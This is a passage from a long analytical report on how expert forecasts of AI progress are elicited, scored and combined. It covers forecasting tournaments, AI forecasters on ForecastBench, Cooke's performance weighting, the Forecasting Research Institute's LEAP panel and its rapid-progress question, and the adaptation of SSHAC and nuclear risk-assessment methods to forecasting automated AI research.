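| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
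| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters were mostly right about benchmarks and badly wrong about revenue. They were unrepresentative of experts as a whole. The organizers had recruited them mainly through social media and a newsletter about AI, most were early in their careers, and half expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, three of the project's staff came 10th, 16th and 41st among 413 entrants. Their worst errors were on RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, where they expected faster progress than occurred.

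Respondents who expected human-level AI after 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as well as those who expected it sooner. Their accuracy therefore doesn't support the respondents' median date of 2030, although AI Futures Project remarks that accurate benchmark forecasts would "naively" suggest that date is about right. Near-term accuracy also did not distinguish the two sides of the long-term argument in the 2022 tournament. A forecaster can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still doubt that they measure what a researcher does. Epoch AI points out that RE-Bench tasks are much cleaner than real AI research.

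In October, the writer Benjamin Todd reviewed 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the broadest recent scorecard. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most and AI experts somewhat less, while the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. In August 2025, as a member of an ongoing expert panel, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, more than most other members expected. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

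Forecasters made their largest error in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. Most forecasters were right, however, to expect no large effect on economic output or employment yet.

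Todd attributes his early mistakes partly to the acceleration of progress in 2024. He could not tell whether the faster pace would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. That was reasonable at the time, and anyone looking at the 2026 acceleration in pretraining loss faces the same decision.

Todd's review is evidence of a consistent error in one direction, but it does not rank forecasters precisely. Todd chose which forecasts to include, and company leaders mostly made statements without probabilities, which cannot be given Brier scores. A period of rapid progress also makes everyone with high expectations look accurate. The 2025 survey is a useful check on this effect, because some of its most optimistic entrants overestimated progress on the two benchmarks closest to AI researchers' daily work.

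### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best human forecasters on questions that resolve soon. *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that the median member of the public ranked 22nd on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting ability, in October 2025, down from second a year earlier. Professional forecasters were still ahead of the AI systems. By July 2026, several AI systems had scores statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best of these systems, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information, and combines forecasts from several models.

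Some ForecastBench questions are generated automatically from data series, such as stock prices, and these favor a machine that can look up many base rates. The others come from prediction markets and similar platforms and often concern new, one-off events. Cassi AI's system also scored higher than the superforecasters' median on this second group, which no AI system had done before. A serious weakness of the comparison is that the superforecasters last gave predictions in 2024, so the institute has to estimate statistically how they would have done on later questions.

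An AI forecaster can answer thousands of questions at little cost, which makes its calibration easier to measure than a person's. It could also provide the baseline that a human panel has to beat. But its record, like a superforecaster's, consists of questions that resolved quickly, and neither record shows how well the forecaster would predict automated AI research.

### Weighting experts by their performance

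If some forecasters are better than others, it makes sense to give the better ones more weight. The Good Judgment Project's best formula did this, and also discounted old forecasts and sharpened the result. In the version that Satopää and colleagues studied in 2022, one factor in a person's weight is 1 minus their average Brier score, raised to a power no greater than 1. This factor gives someone with an average score of 0.1 at most 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3, times the weight of someone with 0.3. People who update their forecasts more often also get more weight.

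That approach needs a long record. In 1991, the mathematician Roger Cooke published a method for expert panels without one, called the "classical model". Before they answer the real questions, the experts answer ten or more test questions from their own field. The organizers know the answers or soon will, but the experts don't. For each quantity, an expert gives a median and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time.

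The method then rates each expert on two qualities. The more important is statistical accuracy, which is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get results at least as far from the ideal as this expert's. With 20 test questions, a calibrated expert should have about two true values fall outside the 90% ranges. If the values outside are split evenly between the two sides, and the rest evenly around the medians, an expert with four outside scores about 0.62 and an expert with ten outside scores about 0.00014. The other quality is informativeness, meaning how narrow the ranges are. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, and experts whose statistical accuracy falls below a cutoff get no weight.

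The resulting weights penalize misses far more heavily than the tournament formula does. If both experts gave equally narrow ranges, the one with four misses would get more than 4,000 times the weight of the one with ten. In practice, one or two people often dominate the combined answer, so the answer from a panel of ten may be the opinion of one person who did well on a short test.

Abigail Colson and Cooke reviewed the evidence in 2017, using 33 professional studies from 2006 to 2015. They compared performance weights with equal weights on the test questions, since the real questions rarely had known answers. Performance weights did better in all but one study when Colson and Cooke used the same questions to set the weights and judge the results, but this is weak evidence because it gives performance weights an advantage. They then set the weights using 80% of the test questions and judged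 the results on the remaining 20%, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights did better in 26 of the 33 studies. If the methods were equally good, performance weights would do this well by chance only about once in 1,000 times.

In the fairer comparison, the performance-weighted answers had only about three quarters of the statistical accuracy of the equally weighted ones, but they were about twice as informative. They scored higher overall because the index multiplies accuracy by informativeness. Someone who wants a usefully narrow answer may accept that trade, but a nuclear regulator who wants the full range of defensible interpretations might not, nor might a government worried that AI research will speed up earlier than most experts expect.

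Critics have also questioned the checks. In 2008 Robert Clemen removed one test question at a time, set the weights using the others, and tried to predict the missing answer. He found no reliable advantage for performance weights. Cooke objected that this test is biased against his method, because removing a question makes the experts who did worst on it look better than they should, and they gain weight just when the method has to predict its answer. The objection is sound, and holding out a fifth of the questions reduces the bias but doesn't eliminate it.

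None of this shows that test questions predict skill on the real question. Splitting a set of test questions shows that people who do well on some of them tend to do well on others of the same kind. In many engineering studies the real question is also of that kind, such as the failure rate of a valve much like the valves in the test. No test questions are that similar to a question about automated AI research. The obvious ones are about next year's benchmark scores, company revenues and measured productivity gains, and in both the 2022 tournament and the 2025 survey, forecasters' results on questions like these were unrelated to their long-run views.

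The choice of test questions could therefore decide the outcome. Weights based on the four AI results in the 2022 tournament would have heavily favored the experts, while weights based on all 38 questions would have left the two groups about equal. Cooke's formula would also treat the four AI results as independent successes or failures, even though they all reflected a single surprise. An organizer using performance weights for AI would need test questions that don't all depend on the same trend, and would have to choose them before knowing which forecasters they favored.

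## Two Forecasting Research Institute panels on AI research and progress

Experts and superforecasters argued for four months in the 2022 tournament on existential risk and ended about as far apart as they began. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, has since tried two other ways of studying disagreement about AI. In a pilot survey with METR, published in August 2025, it asked 18 people how their forecasts would change if AI reached certain milestones. Since mid-2025, it has also asked hundreds of experts new questions roughly once a month through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), so that researchers can score the answers and see who changes their mind.

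### The chance of a threefold acceleration

In the pilot, eight experts and ten superforecasters estimated the probability that effective compute would grow at least as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 through 2023. The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. Both groups doubted that the growth of physical computing power would speed up much. They thought the most likely source of acceleration was post-training, the stages that follow a model's initial training on text.

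METR and the institute also asked for the same probability on the assumption that AI had reached a particular milestone.

| Assumption | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI does better than human researchers at open-ended, month-long research projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| AI exceeds human scores on RE-Bench, a set of day-long research tasks | Little change | Little change |
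| A panel of experts agrees that AI can replace human researchers | Above 50% | Some far more skeptical |

The RE-Bench result made little difference because many participants already expected it by 2027. For example, a participant might give an acceleration a 20% chance and be 90% sure that AI will pass the benchmark. If failure would lower their estimate to 5%, success can raise it only to about 22%, so the benchmark would be informative only if AI failed.

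### What a condition reveals about a disagreement

Conditional questions can help locate the source of a disagreement. A consistent forecaster's overall probability is an average of two conditional ones, weighted by the chance of the milestone:

P(acceleration) = P(milestone) × P(acceleration if reached) + P(no milestone) × P(acceleration if not reached)

The invented forecasters in the next table all think that acceleration is impossible without the milestone.

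| Forecaster | Chance of milestone | Chance of acceleration if reached | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 80% | 25% | 20% |
| Doubts the milestone | 32% | 25% | 8% |
| Doubts its effect | 80% | 10% | 8% |

The two skeptics give the same overall forecast for different reasons. One doubts that AI will reach the milestone, and will agree with the optimist as soon as both know whether it has. The other doubts the milestone's effect, and will still disagree with the optimist if AI reaches it. More measurements of AI's abilities won't help much to resolve that second disagreement, so this skeptic and the optimist would do better to argue about bottlenecks.

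METR concluded that observing whether AI can compete with people on month-long projects would resolve most of the disagreement about acceleration. The medians support this only if AI succeeds. Assuming success, the superforecasters raised their estimate from 8% to 18%, so a failure should lower it below 8%. The experts barely changed theirs, so they either thought success almost certain or thought it had little bearing on acceleration. If we treat each median as one person's forecast, the formula gives 15.5% for the expert after a failure, even if the expert had been 90% sure of success. The gap between the expert and the superforecaster would then probably be no smaller than before, and if both had given the milestone a 30% chance, it would widen from 12 points to 16.

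This calculation is rough, because the person who gave the median answer may differ from one question to the next. METR also warned that some of its group figures were fragile, because participants disagreed by several orders of magnitude on several questions. All eight experts had experience forecasting AI trends, but only five had a relevant advanced degree or research experience in machine learning.

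The groups disagreed much more about what an acceleration would do to society. The survey asked about four extreme events, using measures such as world energy consumption doubling or halving within a year and disasters on the scale of COVID-19. The experts' median estimates were above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' were below 0.5%. Asking both groups to assume a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration did not close the gap. They raised their estimates by similar proportions, which meant a much larger increase in percentage points for the experts.

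The written reasons suggest that the experts and superforecasters were partly answering different questions. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived, and expected AGI to change energy use massively. The superforecasters were split on whether it meant AGI, and thought physical limits and human intervention would probably prevent AGI from having such effects. A conditional question isolates a disagreement only if everyone imagines the same scenario. The survey could have separated the two issues by asking how likely AGI was, given the acceleration, and then how likely each event was, given both.

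People may also not change their minds in the way they predicted. The institute could check this when another group ran a randomized trial of whether language models help novices with laboratory biology. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* explains that the institute planned to record in advance how forecasts of biological risk would depend on the trial's results. The range of forecasts narrowed notably once the participants knew the results. However, the participants had also seen one another's forecasts by then, so part of the convergence may have been the pull toward the median that Dalkey found in his Delphi experiments.

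### Getting the milestones from the people who disagree

Organizers who choose the milestones themselves may miss ones that matter to the participants. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a way of finding these milestones by interviewing 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each participant first estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction (fewer than 5,000 people remaining) by 2100. The interviewer then asked for events that were at least 10% likely and would significantly change this estimate. An event's probability could be conditional on an earlier event, so the answers formed a branching tree.

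The team turned the answers into 75 questions with exact criteria. One would resolve as "yes" if, by 2030, AI systems in some country prevented at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election, or did any of several comparable things.

Eight superforecasters then estimated the probability of each event and how each outcome would change their forecast of extinction. From these answers, McCaslin and colleagues calculated the value of information, which depends on how much a person expects to change their forecast. An event that would change the forecast a lot can still have a low value of information if it is very unlikely. For someone whose forecast of a disaster is 10%, an event with a 1% chance of happening that would raise the forecast to 60% produces an average change of about one point, including the small drop if the event doesn't happen. An event with a 40%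 chance that would raise the forecast to 16% produces an average change of 4.8 points, calculated the same way.

The team compared 13 questions from the interviews with the ten AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two public platforms. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten platform questions. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms (*p* = 0.025). Among questions that resolve between 2050 and 2070, they were 11 times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant.

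The popular questions were a weak baseline, since people often answer a question because the event matters in itself, not because it would tell them about extinction. The scores also measure how much eight people said they would change their forecasts, and McCaslin and colleagues propose checking in 2030 whether people update as they expected. The method is also expensive, and they suggest shorter interviews that produce one or two questions each.

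For automated AI research, a few such interviews could still be worthwhile. The experts in the study tended to value questions about advanced capabilities and alignment, while the superforecasters preferred questions about concrete harms, so a panel with only one kind of member might overlook evidence that would persuade the other. It would be premature to replace the interviewees with AI forecasters, because conditional forecasts remain an open challenge for them. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) puts this challenge first on its list, even though AI forecasters now match the best people on ordinary questions.

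### A panel that answers every month

LEAP is much larger and is meant to represent the experts whom policymakers would consult. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys. The experts were 119 AI policy specialists, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answered the same questions.

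Each survey has five or six questions. Panelists see background data, then enter a probability or a range of estimates and write down their reasons. The median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey. Experts can earn $2,000 a year for taking part, and the institute awards prizes for accuracy and for good reasoning. It intends to run the panel for at least three years and repeat some questions. Sarma and colleagues think repeating questions may help distinguish real changes of mind from noise, which a one-time survey can't do.

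Only about 7% of the people on the institute's lists took part. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement long concerned about AI risk, were overrepresented (28% of respondents, 14% of those invited), and employees of leading AI companies were underrepresented (8% of respondents, 18% of those invited). Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for such differences, and the results hardly changed, which is reassuring. But weighting can't correct for a trait that nobody measured, such as being too busy with successful research to answer surveys.

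For questions about quantities, panelists give the values they think the outcome has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. Murphy and colleagues fit a distribution to each person's answers and pool the distributions. The variance of the pool then has two parts:

total variance = average variance within individuals + variance between individuals' means

The variance of a panel's combined forecast is the average variance within each expert's forecast plus the variance between the experts' means. If one expert expects 20 and another expects 40, each with a standard deviation of 10, both parts equal 100. Across LEAP's questions the split was almost even, with 49% of the variance within individuals and 51% between them. In the 1996 volcano study at Yucca Mountain, disagreement between the experts accounted for only about a third.

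The even split limits how much anyone could gain by finding the best forecaster, because that forecaster would still be uncertain. Reporting only the spread of the experts' best guesses would also leave out about half of the uncertainty. But the 49% depends on how accurately experts judge their own uncertainty. If LEAP's experts give ranges that are too narrow, as experts usually do, the true share of uncertainty within individuals is higher.

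### Forecasts that AI soon overtook

The fourth survey ran from November 20 to December 20, 2025, and covered AI research and development. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

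That result was less dramatic than it sounds. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the score came from a set of 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average would solve at least five out of 15 about 5% of the time. The question also asks for the best score by any model, so a lucky result from any one of them could raise it. Still, AI has also outpaced the panel's forecasts in mathematics, and by May 2026 it had nearly reached another forecast for the end of the year.

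| Question | Median expert | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | 14% | At least 33% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2030 | 75% | 94% by September 2026 |
| AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2030 | 20% chance | OpenAI published a solution in September 2026 |
| Task length at which AI succeeds 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |

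The FrontierMath result is from Todd. The three forecasts that AI outpaced all concern mathematics or programming puzzles, whose answers a computer can check. The survey on AI research also asked about outcomes that depend on companies and budgets. The median expert expected recent graduates and other beginners to remain about 7% of new hires at the largest technology companies, and expected the capacity of very large data centers to grow from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 in 2030. It is too early to score those forecasts, and none of the numbers is a probability that AI research will speed up.

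### How far the panelists moved

In the eighth survey, from April 20 to May 11, 2026, the institute repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about how important AI will be by 2040. Panelists divided their probability among the levels of a scale that the forecaster Nate Silver devised. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity.

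The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who took both surveys. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, roughly halving the gap between the groups. Most participants (74%) stayed within one level of their earlier answer, but 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one.

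If nine months of shared news had driven the changes, most of the big ones should have gone in the same direction. Either people drew opposite conclusions from the same events, or many of them could not reproduce their own earlier answer. Asking some panelists again after a week would show how much their answers vary without new events.

The survey also covered AGI, defined as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of existing before 2100 and, if it does, a median date of 2050. Superforecasters gave the same 80% and a slightly earlier date, 2047. The experts' figures imply a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, although the institute's headline gives that year as the forecast. The overall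 chance probably reaches 50% in the late 2050s.

The superforecasters also expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability sooner than the experts did (2028 versus 2030). In the 2022 tournament, the experts expected faster AI progress than the superforecasters did. The assumption that superforecasters are more skeptical than experts would therefore be a poor basis for adjusting a panel's answers.

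### Twenty-three percent of what?

The best-known dispute about LEAP concerns a question in its first survey. The question described slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI by the end of 2030 and asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would then choose each description as the best match. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%. In the first version of their paper, Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of a world like the rapid scenario.

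Yarrow Bouchard, a forum user, noticed the problem, and titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, explained the difference between the chance of rapid progress, the chance that most panelists will vote for it, and the share who will. The survey question was only about the share. Suppose a panelist thinks that rapid progress has a 23% chance, that 85% of the panel would recognize it, and that 20% would choose "rapid" even if progress were slower. The expected share is then 0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 35%. If a panelist with the same view of how the panel would vote answered 23%, that answer would imply only about a 5% chance of rapid progress.

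The best answer also depended on the scoring rule. The institute used squared error, which rewards giving the mean, 35%. Under absolute error, the best answer would have been 20%, the more likely of the two shares. Few panelists are likely to have worked this out while reading scenarios several pages long, and titotal suspects that many simply gave the probability of rapid progress. At least one superforecaster said he had done so. If most did, the original wording was close to what they meant, but nobody can tell how many did.

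The institute corrected both the paper and its forum announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. It defended the question by arguing that a future vote can be scored, whereas people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true. Ezra Karger, one of the paper's authors, added that the error had no large effect on the five main findings. Both points are fair, but they don't make the 23% usable as a probability. As a remedy, titotal proposed asking for the probability directly and adding a second question that can be scored. This seems clearly better and would take only a minute of each panelist's time.

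Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress, including robots that unload the dishwasher in some homes. A panelist who expected less still had to divide the panel's votes among the three scenarios, and may have taken the slow one as the minimum likely outcome.

Disputes over summaries have continued. Good Judgment, the company that supplies LEAP's superforecasters, complained in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the blog post on the fifth survey left out nuance from the full report. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in how people describe them. The AGI question in the eighth survey also depends on a vote, with AGI counted as existing when more than half of the panelists agree that it does. This time the institute did ask for a probability, but the 80% is still a forecast of the panel's opinion. A forecaster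 who expected colleagues to be slow to admit that AGI had arrived would give a later date.

In newer surveys, panelists make forecasts conditional on the scenarios. The ninth survey, from May and June 2026, covered the risk of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert put this risk at 2% by 2100 if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The tenth survey, described in the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, covered benefits, including a ten-year rise in life expectancy under rapid progress.

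Calculating an overall risk from these answers requires the probability of rapid progress, which the 2025 question did not measure. If progress could only be slow or rapid, a 5% chance of rapid progress would give an overall risk of 2.4%, and a 23% chance would give 3.8%.

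## How the procedures differ, and which differences matter for AI research

The SSHAC procedure, the Delphi method and forecasting tournaments all obtain probabilities from experts, but they emphasize different stages. Most of the work in a SSHAC study comes before anyone gives a final number. Delphi focuses on revising the numbers, and tournaments focus on scoring them once the outcomes are known.

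| | SSHAC procedure (Level 3) | Delphi method | Forecasting tournament |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people estimate | Weights for competing models and values, which an analyst turns into a distribution | A number, date or probability for each question | A probability for an event with a known resolution date |
| Who owns the answer | The evaluators, who must defend it as a team | Nobody; the facilitator reports the median | Each forecaster owns a forecast, and the organizers choose how to combine them |
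| How people interact | Named experts question one another in workshops | Anonymously, through summaries between rounds | Anything from no contact to discussion in online teams |
| What happens to disagreement | It becomes branches of the logic tree | It shrinks between rounds, often without any learning | It stays on record in individual forecasts but disappears from the average |
| Who reviews, and when | An independent panel, from the plan to the final report | Nobody, unless the organizers arrange it | Nobody, but outcomes test each forecast |
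| Evidence of accuracy | No comparison with a simpler method; one repeated study gave nearly the same mean | Beat simple averaging in 12 of 16 studies, mostly with students | Strong on questions that resolve within months; no known link to long-run accuracy |
| Time and cost | One to four years, with at least 14 evaluators and reviewers | A few hours to about four months; cheap | Months to collect forecasts, sometimes years to score them; cheap per person |

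SSHAC, the most expensive procedure, has the least evidence of accuracy, partly because it would take 10,000 years to score a hazard estimate. A government that paid for a SSHAC study of AI would get a more complete and traceable estimate, but not necessarily a more accurate one.

### What each feature prevents, and what would cost less

Separating proponents from evaluators is meant to stop people from favoring their own models. The AI Futures Project did not separate them in August 2026, when Kokotajlo chose the inputs for three methods that gave nearly the same date. Two or three outsiders could have chosen the inputs without seeing the dates they implied, which would have taken days rather than a year. There is little evidence that formal roles work better than this. Teams in the US intelligence tournament were more accurate than people working alone, even though the same members both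 argued and judged.

Covering the full range of defensible views addresses a different problem, that all the modelers may leave out the same possibility. The AI Futures Project's August model had almost ruled out a speed-up that the group thought had arrived by November. An easy remedy is to list every published model and give a written reason for each one excluded. A few interviews like those McCaslin and colleagues held could also reveal missing branches before anyone builds a full logic tree.

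Forecasters can also reserve some weight for "none of these models". If the listed models give an event a 4% chance, and the forecaster reserves 10% of the weight for unknown models and assumes they would give it a 50% chance, the result is 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 50% = 8.6%. The 10% and the 50% are guesses, so readers should be able to see and change them. The reserve goes to possibilities that nobody has examined, unlike the token weight that NRC objects to, which goes to a model that the evaluators have rejected.

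Participatory review catches mistakes while people can still fix them. It might have caught the coarse answer scale in Anthropic's February survey and the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's confusing question about rapid progress. One outside critic and a trial run with five people might have caught both in a day. Full participatory review has a mixed record. The Swiss regulator ordered an earthquake study, followed it from the start, and still rejected the result. Reviewers of a similar study of the central and eastern United States missed an error in the maximum magnitudes.

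A sponsor who can pay for only one of the three features should choose early review, because it would have caught the clearest mistakes in these cases and costs the least. Covering the full range matters more for a government that mainly fears being surprised. The formal roles are the easiest to do without, as long as someone other than a model's author decides how much weight the model gets.

### Testing the analogy with earthquakes

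Faults change over thousands of years, so a hazard study that takes three years is still current when it comes out. A study of AI might be out of date even if it takes only one year. At the five-month doubling time Kokotajlo assumed, the extra speed AI gives software engineers would grow more than fivefold in that time.

The SSHAC guidance partly allows for this, since a team can revise just the part of a study that new evidence affects. The 22 experts at a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) generally wanted something similar for AI. They thought a fixed schedule was not enough and that new evidence, such as the release of a much more capable model, should trigger an update.

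AI could make forecasts easier to update. In the *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, a dashboard the Forecasting Research Institute released in September 2026, several AI models research and forecast catastrophic risks every week. However, Jackson and colleagues warn of circularity when AI systems estimate the risks of systems like themselves, and a forecast of automated AI research would be an especially direct example. The speed objection therefore applies more strongly to a year-long study with one final number than to a short study whose structure stays in use while people update the numbers.

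The lack of precedent is a more serious problem. Small earthquakes are common and follow a regular pattern, which lets seismologists extrapolate to large ones. Forecasters of AI research can also measure smaller speed-ups. METR, for example, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. But no known law connects a twofold speed-up to a tenfold one, and forecasters have only one history of AI to learn from.

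A defender of the analogy can reply that extrapolating to the largest earthquakes is uncertain too. Jackson and colleagues also suggest testing parts of a model when nobody can test the whole, for example by comparing an estimated gain with the result of a randomized trial. This could check an estimate of how much AI speeds up programmers today, but not an estimate of how fast research would go without human researchers. The objection therefore still holds, and the distribution for that part of the tree should be wide.

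Forecasts of both earthquakes and AI involve conflicts of interest, but these are harder to manage in AI. Swiss plant owners paid for a seismic study whose results could cost them money. The SSHAC roles can handle such interests in seismology because an outsider can usually study the same data as the proponent. In AI, outsiders know much less than the companies' own staff. The staff's bias is also hard to correct because it could go either way. The same company may want to seem close to automating research when selling shares, but far from a threshold that brings new safety obligations.

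Secrecy makes this worse. Outsiders must be able to reproduce a SSHAC study, but they can't check the METR report that changed the AI Futures Project's forecast. Participants in the risk modeling workshop favored tiered disclosure, in which the public sees the general findings and trusted technical bodies see the details. They also wanted the people who check a model to be independent, and said an organization shouldn't audit a developer it also sells services to.

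Under tiered disclosure, a cleared panel could reproduce an estimate that the public could not. The panel could also publish its distribution with and without the confidential evidence, if the difference did not reveal too much, so that readers would know how much the forecast depended on evidence they could not check. But a panel can see only what companies let it see, unless a government compels them to share more. The combination of secret data and experts with a stake in the outcome is therefore the hardest of these problems for any procedure to solve.

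The word "defensible" is also hard to apply. Seismologists have no quantitative test for it either and rely on the reviewers' judgment. This works better when reviewers and evaluators agree about what counts as good evidence, and AI experts often disagree about that. Lohn notes in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026) that in a study of disagreement about AI catastrophe, concerned participants were more willing to rely on multi-step theoretical arguments, while skeptics doubted that such arguments were useful.

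Asking evaluators what the whole field thinks, as the original SSHAC guidance did, would not be a neutral solution. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that participants in the 2022 tournament who best predicted other participants' views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe. Choosing evaluators for their knowledge of the community could therefore lower the estimate. A panel could instead require each model to reproduce the data of the past few years, and require its proponents to name an observation that would count against it. Models from both camps could probably meet these requirements, so the objection is more a reason for a wide distribution than a reason to reject the procedure.

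Finally, a forecast might change the speed of AI research, whereas it cannot change whether an earthquake happens. Suppose AI research has a 60% chance of speeding up threefold by some date if the government does nothing, and a 30% chance if it restricts the supply of chips. The government will restrict the supply if a panel publishes a forecast above 50%, and will do nothing otherwise. A forecast above 50% therefore lowers the chance to 30%, and any other forecast leaves it at 60%, so no number the panel publishes can be correct.

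The panel can avoid this by publishing both conditional probabilities, 60% without the restriction and 30% with it. The AI Futures Project did part of this in November by assuming that nobody would deliberately slow development. Only one of the two forecasts can be scored, though, because the government will either restrict chips or not. Conditional forecasts also reduce the problem without eliminating it, because a forecast can affect companies and investors in ways that nobody thought to include as a condition.

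### Nuclear methods that AI researchers have already borrowed

Several groups have adapted probabilistic risk assessment, another method from the nuclear industry. Jackson and colleagues trace its first large-scale use to a 1975 study of reactor accidents. A fault tree starts from a disaster, such as damage to the core, and works backward to the combinations of failures that could cause it. An event tree starts from an initial failure and works forward. The SSHAC procedure estimates how often the ground will shake the plant, but not what will break when it does.

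*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) outlines one way to use risk models in regulation. Developers would build the models, independent experts would audit them, and regulators would compare the results with limits set in advance. All five industries it surveys, from nuclear power to submarine operations, combined probabilities with firm guarantees that certain failures cannot happen. Today's AI systems are too opaque for strong guarantees of that kind.

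Opacity also makes it hard to break a system into parts. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) compares assessing modern AI to modeling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. This is a good objection to using fault trees for AI, but a weaker one to using the SSHAC procedure, which was developed to assess earthquake hazards and so never relied on having a design or a list of components.

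Wisakanto and colleagues respond by estimating risks in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude. Bands suit a rare disaster whose annual probability could be one in a thousand or one in a million, but they are less useful for automated AI research. Forecasts of 12% and 90% would both fall in a band from 10% to 100% and so count as agreement, even though a government might act very differently on them.

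The most detailed method comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, first estimate the risk without AI and then how much AI adds. For cyberattacks, they multiply four quantities:

annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

In an example with invented numbers, 50 groups each make four attempts a year, each attempt has a 10% chance of success, and each success causes $2 million of damage. The expected damage is $40 million a year. If success requires three steps and AI makes success at each step 20% more likely, the expected damage rises by a factor of 1.2³, or about 1.7, to $69 million.

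Experts use the IDEA protocol to give a most likely value and a range for each input. A computer then repeatedly draws random values from the resulting distributions to produce a distribution for the damage. Murray and colleagues cite the nuclear industry's use of expert judgment as a precedent.

The calculation can be badly wrong if it ignores links between the inputs. Suppose experts think AI is equally likely to leave the chance of success at each of the three steps unchanged or to raise it by half. If these effects are independent, there is a 12.5% chance that AI helps with all three steps and makes a successful attack 3.4 times as likely. If the same skill determines success at every step, that chance is 50%. Jackson and colleagues say that most current models assume independence, though this is rarely justified. With ten inputs, there are 45 pairs that could be linked, which is a strong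 reason to keep a model small. Inputs may also be linked in models of automated AI research, since an AI that writes better code may also be better at running experiments.

Other work on AI risk has also relied on Delphi and its relatives:

- *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) connects AI systems' benchmark scores to estimates of risk.
- *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) uses a variant of Delphi to judge claims in a developer's argument that its system is safe. One example is the claim that the developer would take the system offline within a day if the argument failed.
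- MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes a Delphi survey of 272 experts on which AI risks matter most and who should address them.

None of these projects uses the SSHAC procedure, and nobody seems to have proposed it publicly for AI. The workshop on risk modeling recommended some of the same practices, including independent review and a record of the assumptions behind each input. But its participants generally favored keeping several models and comparing them. Computing power might be the main bottleneck in two models whose dates are four years apart, and for some decisions that shared result could matter more than the date. SSHAC evaluators must instead combine the models into one distribution that they are willing to defend.

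Staffing might also be difficult. The workshop's participants thought that very few people understand both AI and the field it might affect, and they considered elicitation slow and expensive. These proposals concern harms such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, or loss of control over AI, and none of them estimates when AI will do most AI research or how much faster progress would then be.

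### Reporting belief and plausibility

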